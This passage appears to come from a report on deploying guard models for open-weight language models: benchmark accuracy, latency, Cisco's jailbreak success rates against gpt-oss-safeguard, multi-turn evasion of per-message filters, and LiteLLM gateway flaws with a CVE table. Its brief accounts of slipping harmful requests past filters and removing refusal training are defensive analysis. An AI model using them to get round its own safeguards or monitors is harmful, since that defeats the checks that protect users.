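Two other benchmarks suggest the opposite. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and final answers, and found that size and the underlying language model were key factors in performance. Guard models built on Alibaba's Qwen generally did better than similarly sized ones built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested filters on several kinds of media. The two smallest models had balanced scores of 32.3 and 46.1, while the largest had the best score, 91.9. One of the two small models still scored 80.3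 on safety alone, because it flagged many harmless requests.

Size is probably a poor guide for choosing between models from different developers, since they differ in training and in how readily they flag a text. Between two versions from the same developer, the larger one is likely the better choice if it is fast enough.

### Accuracy and delay

Artificial Analysis, working with Nvidia, compared specialised guard models, OpenAI's hosted moderation service and two general-purpose gpt-oss models that it instructed to act as filters. Each filter classified 7,232 prompts from three collections. One collection, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts containing words that often occur in harmful ones, which helps identify filters that react to single words.

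No single filter was best in Artificial Analysis's comparison. Some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, while others did less of both. Artificial Analysis suggests a strict filter for medical tools or child safety and a more permissive one for consumer chat. The comparison includes Nvidia's own guard models, though Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently.

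Its main measure, F1, combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. The filter in the example, which catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test in which half the requests are harmful. On the example's own traffic, where about one request in 1,000 is harmful, its F1 would be 0.08. An operator therefore can't use a high published F1 to predict how many harmless requests a filter will block.

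Artificial Analysis also measured how long each model took to judge 450 prompts, sent one at a time to very fast GPUs. The delay would probably be longer on a busy server, where requests share the GPU. A check on the request can often run alongside the main model, which hides much of the delay.

Airbnb's experience suggests that a small filter can be fast enough. Its system needs a score within 200 milliseconds, and Gibson and Elmalaha report that a model with about 2 billion parameters, trained for this one task, returned one in less than 100. Guard models that reason before they answer take longer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for cases where speed matters less than a good, explained verdict.

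### Cisco's test of gpt-oss-safeguard

Cisco attacked two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard and of the ordinary gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made them:

| Model | Successful attacks with one prompt | Successful attacks over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.3% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.6% | 91.8% |

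The safeguard version was easier to attack at both sizes. This is very weak evidence of how well it works as a filter, because Cisco tested all four models as chatbots. OpenAI advises against using the safeguard models for chat, and Cisco says so too. Cisco tested them this way because anyone who downloads the weights can use them as chatbots.

The result still shows that a model named "safeguard" isn't necessarily safe to talk to, so users should never have direct access to the guard model. The percentages also depend on the test. In Cisco's earlier study, attacks on gpt-oss-20b carried out over a conversation succeeded half as often.

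### Streamed answers and long conversations

vLLM usually sends an answer to the user piece by piece. A filter that needs the whole answer has to hold it back until the model has finished. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and the user sees nothing during that time. The gateway could instead check the text after every 50 tokens, which cuts the wait to about a second but requires ten checks. A harmful answer may also look harmless at first, and the gateway can't take back what it has already sent.

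If users can see the model's reasoning, the filter has to check that as well, because of the forbidden content that Ubicloud reported there.

Long conversations are even harder to filter because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages, and a filter that reads each message separately may miss it. If the filter rereads the whole conversation at every turn, then over 20 turns of 500 tokens each it would read 105,000 tokens in total instead of 10,000, though vLLM's cache can save much of the repeated computation. Both Harsh and colleagues and Artificial Analysis tested only single texts, so their scores don't show how well any of these models filters conversations.

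### Other languages and the operator's own rules

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites research in which guard models consistently did worse outside English. Nemotron 3.5 supports 12 languages, but its training prompts were written in English and translated into the others with Google Translate. Machine translation can miss slang and local insults. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) argues for testing filters in the language and setting where people will use them. Pakzad also recommends giving filters tools such as web search. This could help with unfamiliar topics, but it would add delay and require outgoing connections that a careful operator might prefer to block.

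Operators disagree about what counts as harmful. A hospital needs frank answers about overdoses, while a school may want to block them. Some guard models therefore accept a written policy along with each text they check. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this as letting operators use their own categories, definitions and thresholds.

Following several policies at once is difficult for guard models. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives an accuracy on this task of 46.3% for the larger safeguard model and 43.6% for the smaller one. The ordinary gpt-oss models scored about 32%, so the extra training helped, but accuracy is still low. Having a guard model reason about the policy first doesn't always help. In NVIDIA's tests, it raised Nemotron 3.5's score on a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered its score on a film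 producer's policy from 0.86 to 0.73.

An operator can learn more about a filter by testing it on its own traffic than from a benchmark. The operator could label a few hundred real requests, add some harmful ones in each language its users speak, and count how many harmful requests the filter misses and how many harmless ones it blocks at several thresholds.

### The filter's own supply chain

Like the main model, a guard model needs a serving engine, a container image and weights. NVIDIA's instructions for Nemotron 3.5 specify a vLLM version between 0.11.0 and 0.20.2. All of these versions contain flaws that vLLM's developers later fixed, including the API key bypass. An operator who follows the instructions should make sure only the gateway can reach the guard model, or test whether the model also runs on a current version. The guard model also accepts links to images, so its server needs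 the same download limits as the main model's server.

The gateway that connects the filter can be a bigger risk than the filter. LiteLLM, one such gateway, lets administrators write a filter as a Python function, called a custom-code guardrail, that allows, blocks or changes a message. The gateway runs this function, so anyone who can add a filter may be able to run their own code on the gateway.

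LiteLLM restricted what this code could do when an administrator tried it on a test page. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) explains that LiteLLM did not apply these restrictions when somebody saved a filter for real use. The code then ran immediately as root inside the container, without waiting for a user's request.

This flaw requires administrator rights, so it may pose little risk on a well-run gateway. However, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways scanned by Wiz accepted the default master key or required no authentication. LiteLLM's guides print the default key, so any attacker can find it. On gateways without authentication, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator. A stranger could add a malicious filter to either kind of gateway and take it over, and the gateway may hold the keys to other models and handle every user's prompts.

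Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that the scan took place in February 2026 and found 294 open gateways, 191 of which required no authentication. Some of the 294 may have been decoys, since a default key would attract attackers. The scan covered only gateways on the public internet, so the share of open gateways among all LiteLLM installations may be quite different.

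The severity scores for this flaw are misleadingly low for such a gateway. GitLab gives it 4.7, which assumes that the attacker has administrator rights and does limited damage. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* rates it 7.2 because running code on the gateway compromises it completely. If the attacker needs no account, the same formula gives 9.8.

Version 1.82.0 fixed the flaw in February and stopped treating callers without a key as administrators. It didn't replace default keys, so an operator who still uses one has to change it.

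The restrictions on the test page were also weak, relying mainly on a list of forbidden words that researchers bypassed much as they had SGLang's list of dangerous functions. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* describes 569 requests that the company's decoys received between 15 April and 24 May 2026, most of them with guessed keys. The first arrived on the day LiteLLM released the fix. Most were only tests of whether the gateway would run code, but a few were attempts to steal its stored keys or run commands.

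The security company Check Point reported two other ways into the gateway (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes another, which let an ordinary user become an administrator.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59821 | Run code by saving a filter, with administrator rights | 1.82.0 |
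| CVE-2026-35029 | Change the gateway's configuration and run code, with any account | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Redirect the gateway's requests and obtain its keys to other models | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-40217 | Escape the restrictions on filter code | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-47101 and CVE-2026-47102 | Become an administrator, starting from an ordinary account | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Use tools connected to the gateway, without a valid key | 1.84.0 |

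The last flaw doesn't give an attacker the rights needed to add a filter, but attackers have used it. Wiz's decoys recorded an attack on 7 July, ten weeks after the fix and a day before the flaw's identifier became public.

An operator should therefore run LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later, which also avoids the two malicious releases from March. It also helps to keep the administrator's pages off the internet and use the image that doesn't run as root. An operator who only needs a guard model's verdict has no reason to let anyone add Python code to the gateway.

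### Who should supply the filter?

Developers of open-weight models mostly leave filtering to whoever runs them. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard but says its users decide "how, if at all," to act on its classifications. NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI a shared responsibility and tells companies to check that its guard model suits their industry. Cisco, which sells safety controls, argues that organisations deploying open-weight models need to add such controls themselves.

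There are good reasons to expect more from developers. They know their model's weaknesses, and they could test one filter with it and publish the error rates, which would save thousands of operators from repeating the work. They could also include the filter in the standard installation, turned on by default. But they can't stop an operator from turning it off, and one set of rules wouldn't suit both a hospital and a school.

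Hosting companies can enforce a filter because they control access to the model, but they disagree about whether they should. Fireworks AI leaves filtering to its customers, while Ubicloud proposes adding a layer of filters to open-weight models. A host's filter may block legitimate work, as Hugging Face discovered, and it does not protect an organisation that runs the model itself.

The disagreement depends partly on whom the filter is meant to protect. The operator is best placed to run a filter that protects an organisation's users or keeps employees from misusing the model, because the operator knows who these people are and what their work requires. But an operator's filter can't protect the public from people who download a model to misuse it, because those people are the operators. They can leave out the filter and remove the model's refusal training.
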